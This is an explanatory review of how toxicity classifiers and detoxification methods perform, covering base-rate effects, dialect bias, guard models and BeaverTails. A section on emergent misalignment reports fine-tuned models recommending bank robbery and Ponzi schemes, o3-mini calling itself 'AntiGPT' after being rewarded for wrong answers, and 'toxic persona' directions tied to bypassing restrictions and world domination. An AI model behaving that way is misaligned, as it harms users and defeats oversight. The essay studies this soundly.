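The classifier is equally good in every row, but as toxic outputs become rarer, false positives make up more of what it flags. The flagged share of outputs therefore falls more slowly than the toxic share, as in the earlier example of a classifier that catches 90 percent of toxic text.

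### What changes when the score is the target

In practice, developers use a classifier to decide what text to remove. This has a different effect from removing toxic text without regard to the classifier, which is what the base-rate calculation assumes.

In the first row of the table, 100 of 1,000 outputs are toxic, and the classifier flags 80 of them along with 18 harmless ones. If the developer uses this same classifier to remove 95 percent of the outputs it flags, about 907 outputs remain. The classifier still flags four toxic outputs among them, but the 20 toxic outputs it missed also remain.

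The flagged share has fallen by about 94 percent, from 9.8 to 0.5 percent, while the true toxic share has fallen by about 74 percent, from 10 to 2.6 percent. Precision is still 82 percent because the filter removed true and false positives in equal proportion, but the detection rate has fallen from 80 to 17 percent. Base rates alone would lead a developer to overestimate the remaining toxicity, but optimising against the score leads them to underestimate it.

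Welbl's output filter falls between these cases because it used a different classifier from the one that graded the results. Two classifiers will probably both flag "You are an idiot" but make different mistakes on other text. If the filter removes 95 percent of the 80 toxic outputs that Perspective flags but only half of the 18 harmless ones, 4 toxic and 9 harmless outputs remain, and Perspective's precision is about 31 percent. The beer description fits this explanation, since it came from a model with both filters and the output filter had probably not flagged it.

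The published results can't show how much each effect contributed, but base rates and a fixed error rate of 2 percent can't fully explain them. If 1 percent of non-toxic prompts yield a flagged continuation in 25 tries, at most about 1 percent of all continuations are flagged. Either Perspective's false-positive rate was already that low on the standard model's text, or the interventions made the model write less of the harmless text that Perspective flags.

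People have to read texts that a classifier scored low to find out how much abuse it misses. Welbl and colleagues included such texts, and the average human toxicity rating still fell, so missed abuse didn't cancel out the gains.

### Why "gay" became more common among the flagged texts

The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 percent of the standard model's responses to the benchmark's prompts, and in 4.1 percent of those that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. After the strictest data filter, the latter share rose to 30.2 percent. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent.

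The filter made ordinary insults rarer, so texts that Perspective flags for other reasons became a larger share of the flagged outputs. The share mentioning "gay" rose by a factor of about 7.4, but this doesn't mean that the filtered model wrote more about gay people. If the total number of flagged outputs fell by a larger factor, fewer flagged outputs mentioned "gay" than before.

As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 of these continuations, chosen at random, and judged 32 percent to be false positives, 34 percent toxic and 34 percent unclear. With so few texts and only one reader, the true share of false positives could easily be 20 or 45 percent.

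The low thresholds may have made the bias worse. Welbl and colleagues note that moderators should use thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9, and that Jigsaw's work on reducing bias focused on high scores. A filter set at 0.05 deletes documents that Perspective scores as very probably harmless, so even a small unfair increase in the score of an article about gay marriage could get it removed.

### What filtering costs the model

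A model's loss on a text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to each actual next token. If the loss rises by 0.17, the geometric mean of these probabilities falls by about 16 percent. The table shows the filtered models' loss on web pages that Perspective scored below 0.1, on pages it scored at 0.5 or more, and on Wikipedia articles. The last column gives accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict its final word.

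| Model | Mild web text | Toxic web text | Wikipedia | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| Trained on scores up to 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Trained on scores up to 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Trained on scores up to 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| Standard, 417 million parameters | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

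The strictest filter raised the model's overall loss to roughly that of a model less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, the filtered model did worse than the smaller one. This may be partly because LAMBADA's passages come from novels, which toxicity filters tend to remove.

The increase in loss on toxic web text is partly intended, since a developer who filters out abuse wants the model to assign it a low probability. It becomes a problem if a user needs the model to understand an insult, or if Perspective has labelled harmless text as toxic. The milder filters seem a much better trade-off. They hardly changed the loss on mild web text, and the threshold of 0.2 cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44 to 28 percent.

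A shortage of training text probably isn't the main reason for the losses, because the team saw no sign that the models had overfitted to the smaller datasets. But the team didn't compare them with a model trained on a random 22 percent of C4, which would have settled the question.

Human raters noticed hardly any of this. They judged 97 or 98 percent of the text comprehensible, and about as much of it grammatical, for every version of the model. Their ratings for staying on topic and in style ranged only from 0.89 to 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the standard model. A model can evidently become much worse at predicting text in general while still writing short passages that look fine. Raters who see only a model's output also can't tell what it has stopped producing.

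### Larger losses on text about women and minorities

Welbl and colleagues then asked whether the filter damaged the model more on some subjects than on others. They used 3,204 Wikipedia sentences about actors and 7,657 about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. For each group they calculated the loss gap, which is the filtered model's loss minus the standard model's loss on the same text. Subtracting the standard model's loss avoids blaming the filter when a group's text was already harder to predict.

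The standard model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more for text about female actors. Among the ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans and least for text about European Americans. Before filtering, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any group, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, so the filter introduced a new disadvantage.

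The standard model already did worse on AAE than on White-aligned English (WAE). Its loss was 5.53 on 10,000 AAE tweets and 4.77 on 10,000 WAE tweets, probably because AAE makes up only about 0.07 percent of the documents in C4. Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on AAE. This may be because Perspective scored 27.9 percent of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of the WAE tweets.

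The team also used the tweets as prompts, and here people and the classifier disagreed.

| Model | Prompts with a flagged continuation, AAE | Prompts with a flagged continuation, WAE | Average human rating, AAE | Average human rating, WAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective still gave the filtered model's output higher toxicity scores when the prompt was in AAE, but human raters found similar toxicity after both kinds of prompt. The likely explanation is that the model continued AAE prompts in AAE, and Perspective scored the text as more toxic because of the dialect.

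That interpretation is likely but not certain. The human ratings come from 100 texts per cell and have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so a moderate difference could go undetected. The classifier's figure also depends on the worst of 25 continuations, so it would reflect occasional toxic continuations that an average human rating could obscure.

Welbl and colleagues gave the annotators no information about dialect, although such information had made people less likely to call AAE offensive in Sap's 2019 experiment. They defend this choice by arguing that a language model has no identity, so it isn't safe for it to use reclaimed slurs, even if members of the group can use them among themselves. A Black user who wants a chatbot to answer in their own dialect might disagree, and the team accepts that its approach would be wrong for some applications.

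### The same losses with other methods

Detoxification methods other than data filtering also have uneven drawbacks. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four on a medium-sized GPT-2: further training on non-toxic text (DAPT), PPLM, GeDi, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. All four used training data from Civil Comments.

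Their dialect comparison has an advantage over Welbl's because each AAE tweet had a WAE equivalent, so the two sets expressed the same content. A third set contained 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Mexican". The team used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the test sets, then measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English (WAE) and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority, which correspond to increases in loss of about 0.74 and 1.46. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English (AAE) as on WAE. Increasing GeDi's strength raised that ratio to nearly 400.

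GeDi's usual strength setting is 30, but the team had to lower it to 0.3 for the main comparison because perplexity became almost infinite. Perplexity here, including the figure of 400, measures how well a steered model predicts tweets that people wrote. A method designed to avoid certain words will do badly on any tweet that contains them, even if its own output is readable.

Xu and colleagues gave each model the first half of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets and had it write 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the unmodified GPT-2. They found every detoxified model's output less toxic but worse in other ways. More than 80 percent of the workers judged GeDi's text less on topic than GPT-2's, and every method except further training produced less fluent text.

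Quality was lower after AAE prompts on every measure, though the percentages are rough because there were only 50 prompts per dialect. All four methods tended to change the subject, and workers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic only half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts. In one example, GeDi continued the WAE version of a tweet with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

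Welbl's raters, by contrast, saw almost no loss of quality. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Xu's workers compared two texts side by side, which makes small differences easier to notice than rating one text at a time. Welbl's team discarded PPLM's most repetitive outputs before the rating. And tweets differ more than web pages do from the text most of these models were trained on.

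Xu and colleagues note that they trained the methods on news-site comments and tested them on tweets, so some of the damage comes from the change of domain and would have occurred even with perfectly fair labels. The change could also affect the dialect gap. Both test sets consist of tweets, but AAE tweets probably resemble news-site comments less than WAE tweets do.

The paper attributes the gap to biased training data, in which text by and about minorities is labeled toxic too often. This explanation rests on earlier research, and the team doesn't test it directly, for example by repeating the experiment with labels from AAE speakers. Welbl's results make it more plausible, because a data filter applied to ordinary web pages also hurt AAE more. Neither study shows how much of the gap better labels would close. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55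 technical reports on language models and tested the filters that developers use. They found a similar side effect in training data, where the filters removed harmful text but also left vulnerable groups less well represented.

### Why a small rise in loss doesn't prove fairness

Xu and colleagues left output filtering out of their perplexity comparison because it doesn't change the underlying model. But users see only the text that passes the filter, so Welbl and colleagues calculated the loss of the model and filter together. They found that this combined loss is a poor measure of what the filter does.

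Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes a text x of n tokens, and c(x) the probability that the filter accepts it. If the filter rejects a text, the model tries again. The combined system then writes x with probability

p′(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate over everything the model writes. Suppose that the filter accepts even the worst text with some small probability ε, so that it can't loop forever. Since c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1,

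p′(x) ≥ ε × p(x)

The loss per token is −ln p(x) / n. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by n gives

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

A filter that classified every text about an actress as toxic and accepted only one in 100 million of them would have ε = 10⁻⁸, so −ln(ε) would be about 18.4. On a 500-token article, the loss would rise by at most 18.4/500 = 0.037 per token, less than a quarter of the increase that the strictest data filter caused on mild web text. Yet if half of the model's articles about actors had been about women before filtering, only about one in 100 million would be afterward.

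The filter adds its penalty once per document, and the loss averages it over every token, so the penalty raises the loss less in longer documents. On a 50-token passage, the same filter could raise the loss by up to 0.37, which researchers would probably notice.

Using the team's own output filter to choose the best of four texts raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13, depending on which of the six groups was tested. A filter that is badly biased against one of the groups could still produce upper limits this small and even.

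The bound holds only for filters that accept or reject whole texts. PPLM and GeDi intervene at every token, so their penalties can add up over a document, as the ratio of 400 shows. But Welbl and colleagues advise the same caution for filtered training data. A new model that learned to imitate the accepted outputs perfectly would have the same small loss gap and the same bias as the filtered system. A large gap is therefore good evidence that a method treats a group worse, but a method can do so and still have a small gap. Counting how often the model writes about each group before and after detoxification would be a more direct test.

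### Whether chat models show the same pattern

The models in both studies only continued text. Today's chat models are also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so the results may not carry over. It is hard to find a full repeat of either experiment on recent chat models with human ratings and a comparison of dialects, though other recent work covers parts of the question. Judging by its title, the closest is *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), which is presented as a comprehensive replication study.

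*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains a small parallel to the fall in precision. The researchers edited the parameters of Qwen2-7B so that it would refuse harmful requests, then had a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and two people judge 100 answers. The last column is calculated from the published counts and agreement rates.

| Qwen2-7B, in English | Judge says unsafe | People say unsafe | Judge's "unsafe" verdicts that people share |
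|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 84 | 88 | 84 of 84 |
| After the weaker method | 31 | 29 | 29 of 31 |
| After the stronger method | 7 | 3 | 3 of 7 |

The judge agreed with people on 96 percent of answers both before editing and after the stronger method. Before editing, all its mistakes were unsafe answers it missed. After the stronger method, all its mistakes were false alarms, and they outnumbered the answers that were actually unsafe. The high agreement rate doesn't show this because nearly all the answers had become safe. The numbers are tiny, and the test concerns compliance with harmful requests rather than rude language, but the base-rate problem clearly isn't confined to Perspective.

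In the same study, broken models passed as safe, as they had in Beniwal and Singh's. After strong editing, Llama 3 and two Mistral models answered almost entirely in repetitions such as "Car. Car. Car.", which the judge counted as safe. The researchers now count repetition as a failure, as a human rater would.

Detoxification papers still tend to measure success with classifiers. *UniDetox* (2025), *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) and *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) all count outputs that Detoxify scores above 0.5. Switching from Perspective to Detoxify changes which harmless texts get flagged, but most flagged outputs will still be false positives once toxic outputs are rare enough.

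The loss of general ability from detoxification has become harder to predict. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) detoxified the multilingual model Aya Expanse 8B with training data in one language at a time and measured perplexity on neutral text in seven languages. Average perplexity was 35 before detoxification. Training in Spanish raised it by about 88, and training in German lowered it by about 11. The average improved for several of the training languages, although the paper concludes that detoxification harms the model's general knowledge.

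In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) come closest to Xu's question about which users end up with a worse model, though they study languages instead of dialects and safety training as a whole instead of toxicity. They took four large chat models and made a copy of each with its tendency to refuse removed. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, in six languages, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. They measured the helpfulness lost to safety training by how often GPT-5-mini preferred the copy's answer.

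For most of the models, this loss was greater in other languages than in English. Refusals explained only part of it. On two of the three question sets, the original models refused barely more often than the copies, but their answers were less detailed and less practical, which a count of refusals would not show.

For Qwen3-32B, the loss of usefulness was 57 percent in English and between 44 and 56 percent in Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai and Arabic, so Yoon and colleagues overstate their finding when they say that speakers of other languages consistently lose more. English also had the largest loss in the paper's cleanest comparison, between two smaller models that the team trained to differ only in whether they received safety examples. Those examples were all in English, so they probably had less effect on answers in other languages. Speakers of those languages lost less usefulness but presumably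 also gained less protection.

Recent evidence on AAE is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports bias against the dialect in reward models, which developers use to train chat models on human preferences. A chat model could therefore learn to avoid AAE even if no one runs a toxicity classifier. By contrast, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had its safeguards removed. When the two answered questions in AAE, their accuracy differed by only 1 percent, but the version without safeguards wrote in noticeably simpler language. The paper interprets this as a sign that safeguards may limit how much a model adjusts its style to the user's dialect. A model that simplified its answers to everyone would produce the same result, so the comparison also needs answers to questions in standard English.

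*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives a model the first part of a text in AAE or standard English and measures the perplexity of a continuation in each dialect. If a model treats the dialects alike, it should assign lower perplexity to the AAE continuation when the text begins in AAE. Running this test on a chat model before and after its safety training would show whether that training makes the model worse at AAE.

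## Whether a less toxic model is a safer model

After a developer detoxifies a language model, readers find less abuse in its output. A safer model must also do less harm, which depends on both its wording and what happens to the people who use it. A model can become less toxic without becoming less harmful, and vice versa, as these invented examples show.

| | Likely to do harm | Unlikely to do harm |
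|---|---|---|
| Abusive wording | "You're pathetic, and everyone is sick of you," to a user who has said they are lonely | A history lesson that quotes a racial slur from an old newspaper |
| Polite wording | "I'm sorry about your chest pain. There's no need to see a doctor, so just rest for a few days." | "The library opens at nine on Saturdays." |

A safety measure has to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, whereas a toxicity classifier mostly detects whether text is toxic. Detoxification makes a model safer if it removes toxic text that does harm, such as an insult to a lonely user, without adding harmful text that isn't toxic, such as polite but dangerous advice about chest pain.

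Sometimes the words of a message aren't enough to show whether it is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult might send this to a 13-year-old, or an older sibling might send it while planning a surprise present. A classifier that sees only the message has to give it the same score in both cases. The safety of a chatbot's answer can also depend on the reader, since a dose of medicine that suits an adult could poison a small child.

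### Toxicity scores and harm judgements on the same answers

The most direct comparison comes from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023). *BeaverTails* aimed to judge a chatbot's answer together with the question, instead of scoring each for toxicity. The test had 140 questions meant to provoke bad answers, ten for each of 14 kinds of harm, including hate speech, theft, privacy violations and drug abuse. Four chat models (Alpaca-7B, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5) answered every question. Human annotators, GPT-4 and the team's own moderation model then judged whether each of the 560 question-answer pairs was harmful.

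The team also ran the pairs through Perspective, which gave consistently low scores to the two Alpaca models' answers about terrorism, animal abuse, unethical behaviour, and drugs and weapons, even where all three judges agreed that the answers were harmful. This may be because harmful answers can be politely worded. In another example from the paper, Alpaca-7B was asked how to steal from a grocery store and recommended careful planning, in the tone of self-help advice and with no rude language.

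Perspective also flagged some answers about sex from Vicuna and GPT-3.5 that the judges considered harmless. These false alarms are weaker evidence than the missed harm, because the team scored each question and answer as one text, so an explicit question could raise the score of a harmless answer. Scoring them together can't explain the missed harm, since those texts scored low even with the malicious question included.

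Adding text without suspicious words also tended to lower the toxicity score, so a long, courteous answer could score low despite containing one dangerous sentence. A model trained to minimise this score might learn to pad its answers.

OpenAI's moderation service, which had separate categories for violence and self-harm, did somewhat better. It flagged the Alpaca models' answers most often and GPT-3.5's least often, as the judges did. But it flagged none of the Alpaca answers about terrorism, privacy violations, or drugs and weapons, although all three judges had called at least half of those answers harmful. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the service's narrower list of harms.

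The team had an interest in the outcome because they were proposing their own moderation model as an alternative and used it as one of the judges. The paper describes Perspective's results in words and gives the figures in a separate worksheet. The human and GPT-4 judgements still make the main finding credible, since neither depended on the team's model.

Harm judgements are also imperfect, though people may agree on them more than on toxicity. In the full BeaverTails dataset, crowd workers agreed 82 percent of the time on whether a pair was safe. They called about 55 percent of pairs unsafe, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 51 percent. Correcting for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does gives roughly

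(0.82 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.63,

compared with 0.48 for toxicity in Welbl and colleagues' study. However, Ji and colleagues hired only annotators who matched the researchers' answers at least 90 percent of the time on a test. They also rejected batches of labels that fell short of the same standard. Some of the agreement therefore reflects training people to share the researchers' view of harm.

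Among newer models, a less toxic model can also be less safe. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepMath-Zero had lower toxicity scores than Claude Sonnet 4 in all five categories for which the paper gives both measures. But DeepMath-Zero gave unsafe answers in 53 to 94 percent of tests, compared with 27 to 32 percent for Claude.

### When text against hate looks offensive

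Classifiers can also give bad scores to text that people write to reduce harm. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) used language models to write replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. They compared these with 360 replies to hate speech that trained staff of non-governmental organisations had written, taken from the CONAN and MT-CONAN collections. Detoxify scored each reply for toxicity, and a second classifier trained on tweets estimated how likely it was to be offensive.

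| Replies | Average offensiveness | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, CONAN | 0.745 | 0.076 |
| Human experts, MT-CONAN | 0.745 | 0.062 |
| Language model, final version | 0.725 | 0.061 |

Judging by the averages and their spread, the offensiveness classifier would reject most of the experts' replies at a threshold of 0.5, while Detoxify would accept at least nine in ten. A platform that used the offensiveness classifier would delete much of the counterspeech it presumably wants to keep.

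Kronfeld and colleagues suggest that the offensiveness classifier reacts to the hateful claim, which a reply has to repeat to answer it. That seems plausible, but Detoxify gave low scores to replies containing the same repeated claims. The claims may contain few of the insults and swear words that Detoxify has learned to recognise. Scoring the replies again with the repeated claims removed would test the explanation.

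The low toxicity scores don't prove much about safety either. Kronfeld and colleagues call this comparison a safety analysis, but they acknowledge they didn't check the replies' facts. Their system also deliberately used rhetorical techniques such as fear mongering and card stacking (presenting only the evidence for one side). They say the system excludes deceptive tactics, but a toxicity score can't confirm this because a politely worded falsehood would still score low.

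### The case for reducing toxicity anyway

Abuse is itself a harm, because an insult can hurt the person who reads it even if nobody follows dangerous advice or commits a crime. Welbl's annotators reported that reading toxic text affected their well-being, even though they were paid to read it and it wasn't aimed at them. Kronfeld and colleagues cite research that links online hate speech, in some settings, to hate incidents and violence offline. That research concerns social media posts, so it may apply less to a chatbot that insults one user in private.

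How much toxicity matters depends on the product. Abusive language might be among the most serious failures in a reading companion for children, but in a tool that answers medical questions it would probably matter much less than wrong answers.

Fast scoring is especially useful because failures in a good model are rare, so measuring them takes many answers. Suppose one model writes an abusive answer 1 percent of the time and a new version does so 0.5 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a developer needs about 4,700 answers from each. If three people read every answer, they must make about 28,000 judgements. A classifier that takes a tenth of a second per text can score all 9,400 answers in about 16 minutes. Its false positives limit what such a comparison can show, but a developer could still use its scores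 to decide which answers people should read.

Different classifiers also give fairly similar results on ordinary social media text. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that, in its sample of tweets, Perspective's toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with the highest score from OpenAI's moderation service. The first correlation is partly due to Detoxify being trained on data from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective. The second is more informative because OpenAI's service uses different categories. However, two classifiers can agree closely because both give high scores to the same swear words.

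A falling toxicity score often reflects a real improvement, since human toxicity ratings in Welbl's study fell along with it. Someone who wants fewer insults from a model therefore has good reason to use a toxicity classifier, as long as people check a sample of its classifications.

### A "toxic persona" inside the model

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a possible link between toxicity and broader misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code could make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

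In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

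To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. The method worked as follows:

1. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle of GPT-4o, which gave 2.1 million directions.
2. They gave the model 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and picked the 1,000 directions whose average strength had risen most.
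3. They steered the model with each of these directions by adding a multiple of it to the activations.
4. They kept the ten directions that most strongly controlled misaligned answers, while limiting incoherent answers to 10 percent.

If h is an activation, d is a direction and α is the chosen strength, then the steered activation is

h′ = h + αd.

One direction had an especially strong effect, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" after the kinds of text that activated it. A positive α made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and a negative α suppressed them in the models trained on bad advice. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the direction's strength and saw the behaviour change.

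The experiment doesn't show that misaligned answers are toxic in Jigsaw's sense. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The answer "Rob a bank" meets that definition without insulting anyone. The persona did sometimes appear in words, but in the reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini models wrote before answering. Some of these models called themselves a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" after researchers had rewarded them for incorrect answers.

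### Whether surface toxicity works as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that removing toxic examples from the training data may not prevent broader misbehaviour, even if a toxic persona drives it. Models trained on subtly wrong advice became slightly more misaligned than models trained on obviously wrong advice, even though the subtle answers looked more like competent help. Part of that difference may come from the grading, because models trained on the obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the graders excluded as incoherent.

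A follow-up from August 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, gives a clearer test. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. The dataset's creators had already removed overtly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, as ranges across the three subjects.

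| Model | After sound advice | After subtly harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–0.4% | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0–0.4% | 21–27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–0.4% | 17–28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 25–35% |

Models trained on data that had passed the classifiers were still badly misaligned. The classifiers were designed to detect danger rather than rudeness, but a toxicity classifier would probably have flagged even less of the courteous medical advice.

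Vetter and colleagues also looked for the internal directions behind the change. The harmful training strengthened directions for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, and it weakened those for refusals, empathy and responding to a crisis. Manipulation often works better when it is polite, so it may be harder to see in a model's wording than sarcasm.

Steering also showed that a "toxic persona" can be grandiose or moralising as well as abusive. One direction in Gemma 3 made the model call itself a "harmful assistant" and led to misaligned answers 62 percent of the time. In Gemma 2, the three most effective directions produced declarations of world domination, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. Random directions from the same pools almost never produced coherent misalignment in the three models where the team tried them, so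 disturbing the activations alone didn't cause the effect.

Wang and colleagues found that the strength of the toxic persona direction inside the model was a useful warning sign. It distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and it sometimes rose before the team's tests of the answers showed any misalignment. Measuring it requires access to the model's activations, and it differs from a toxicity score for the answers.

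A toxicity score could still be a partial warning. Suppose that 5 percent of newly trained models are misaligned, and that toxicity rises noticeably in 40 percent of the misaligned models and 10 percent of the others. These numbers are invented. Bayes' rule then gives

P(misaligned | toxicity rose) = (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.17

P(misaligned | toxicity did not rise) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.03

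A rise in the toxicity score more than triples the probability of misalignment, which would justify an investigation. An unchanged score lowers that probability only from 5 percent to about 3, so it would be a bad reason to skip other tests. Researchers could replace these invented figures with measured ones by training many models on good and bad advice and scoring their answers for toxicity.

The findings also complicate the case for removing sinister text from a model's original training data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful directions, and found many stories about villains and domination. Further training on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote based on them did. The format or the machine-written phrasing therefore seems to matter as well as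 the subject. However, the team trained finished models, so the experiment can't show how a model would behave if it had never read about villains.

### What evaluations count as safety

Researchers still sometimes treat a low toxicity score as evidence that a model is safe. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, gives models toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and uses Perspective to classify the continuations. It reports the fraction labelled "Safe".

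*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) measures toxicity by averaging Perspective scores on models' answers to prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Most models scored low, and the paper concludes that current designs are generally effective at minimising toxic output. This may be true of rude language, but low scores are weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because a polite refusal and a polite set of dangerous instructions can both score low.

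Other researchers have kept the word "detoxification" but changed what they measure. In *DSCD*, for example, Dong and colleagues measured how often models gave safe answers to harmful requests. A reader who saw only that word could think the paper was about abusive language.

Two other measures cover behavior that a toxicity score can miss. The policy-violation rate is the share of answers that break a developer's written rules, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. The table shows how each measure should treat three kinds of answer, assuming that the toxicity score depends only on wording and that the other two measures are judged without error.

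| Measure | Polite but dangerous advice | Slur quoted in a history lesson | Refusal of a harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | Good result | Possibly a bad result | Good result |
| Policy-violation rate | Bad result | Good result | Good result |
| Over-refusal rate | Not covered | Good result | Bad result |

A model that refused everything would have excellent toxicity and policy-violation results, so neither is enough without a measure of over-refusal.

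These academic evaluations don't show which of these measures the leading developers now report. Finding out would require comparing their 2026 system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's definition of misalignment in Wang and colleagues' study shows that a major developer's researchers can measure bad behaviour without considering whether it is rude, but that was a research experiment, not a routine report on a product.

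### What the score would have to predict

To count as a general safety measure, a toxicity score would have to predict how much harm a model does. That harm depends on how often each kind occurs and how serious it is:

total harm = sum over all kinds of harm of (frequency × average severity)

Suppose abuse accounts for 10 percent of a model's total harm, and polite but dangerous answers account for the other 90 percent. If detoxification cuts abuse by three quarters and nothing else changes, total harm falls by 7.5 percent. But if the polite answers also become 10 percent more harmful, they add 9 percent, and the model ends up slightly more harmful despite a much better toxicity score. These numbers are invented, but a developer who knows only the toxicity score can't rule out this outcome.

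A convincing study would measure the toxicity of many models, or many versions of one model, in the usual way. People who hadn't seen the scores would judge the harm in a broad sample of complete conversations, including polite ones. The researchers would then check whether models with lower scores did less harm, and whether the score still helped predict harm after accounting for how often each model complied with dangerous requests. They would also have to repeat the test after training a model to lower its score, because a relationship that holds across ordinary models might fail once a developer optimises for a low score.

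None of these comparisons has shown that a less toxic model is a safer one. Making text less toxic, as in Welbl's study, is only part of reducing harm. Ji and colleagues compared only four models and didn't test whether the score improved predictions.

Even their judges assessed only what an answer might lead to. Evidence about real consequences is much harder to get, and for some harms researchers don't even have a suitable written test. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset, in any language, that pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same words for grooming, coercion or scams.

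## Guard models and language-model judges as replacements

Toxicity classifiers often miss polite but dangerous answers, and Perspective, the one researchers used most, closes at the end of 2026. Its most likely successors are guard models, language models trained to judge whether a request or answer breaks a written policy. The policy can cover weapons or self-harm as well as insults. Researchers also use general-purpose models such as GPT-4o as judges, with a prompt that describes what to flag.

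### How guard models reach a verdict

Google's ShieldGemma answers a yes-or-no question. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, give the model a policy and a text and ask whether the text violates the policy. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but the score uses only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

score = [P(Yes)^(1/T) + α] / [P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α]

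The team set T to 1 and α to 0 in its tests, so the score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.18, the score is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. Raising T to 2 would lower this score to 0.67, and raising α to 0.1 instead would lower it to 0.75. Raising either setting pulls scores towards 0.5, so anyone who reports a ShieldGemma score should also report both values.

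Other systems return different kinds of output:

| System | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (Google) | One policy and a request, or a request with its answer | A score from 0 to 1 |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | A list of hazard categories and a conversation | "Safe" or "unsafe", and the categories violated |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | A request, with or without an answer | Separate yes-or-no flags for a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal |
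| Moderation endpoint (OpenAI) | Text or images | A score for each of OpenAI's categories, and an overall flag |

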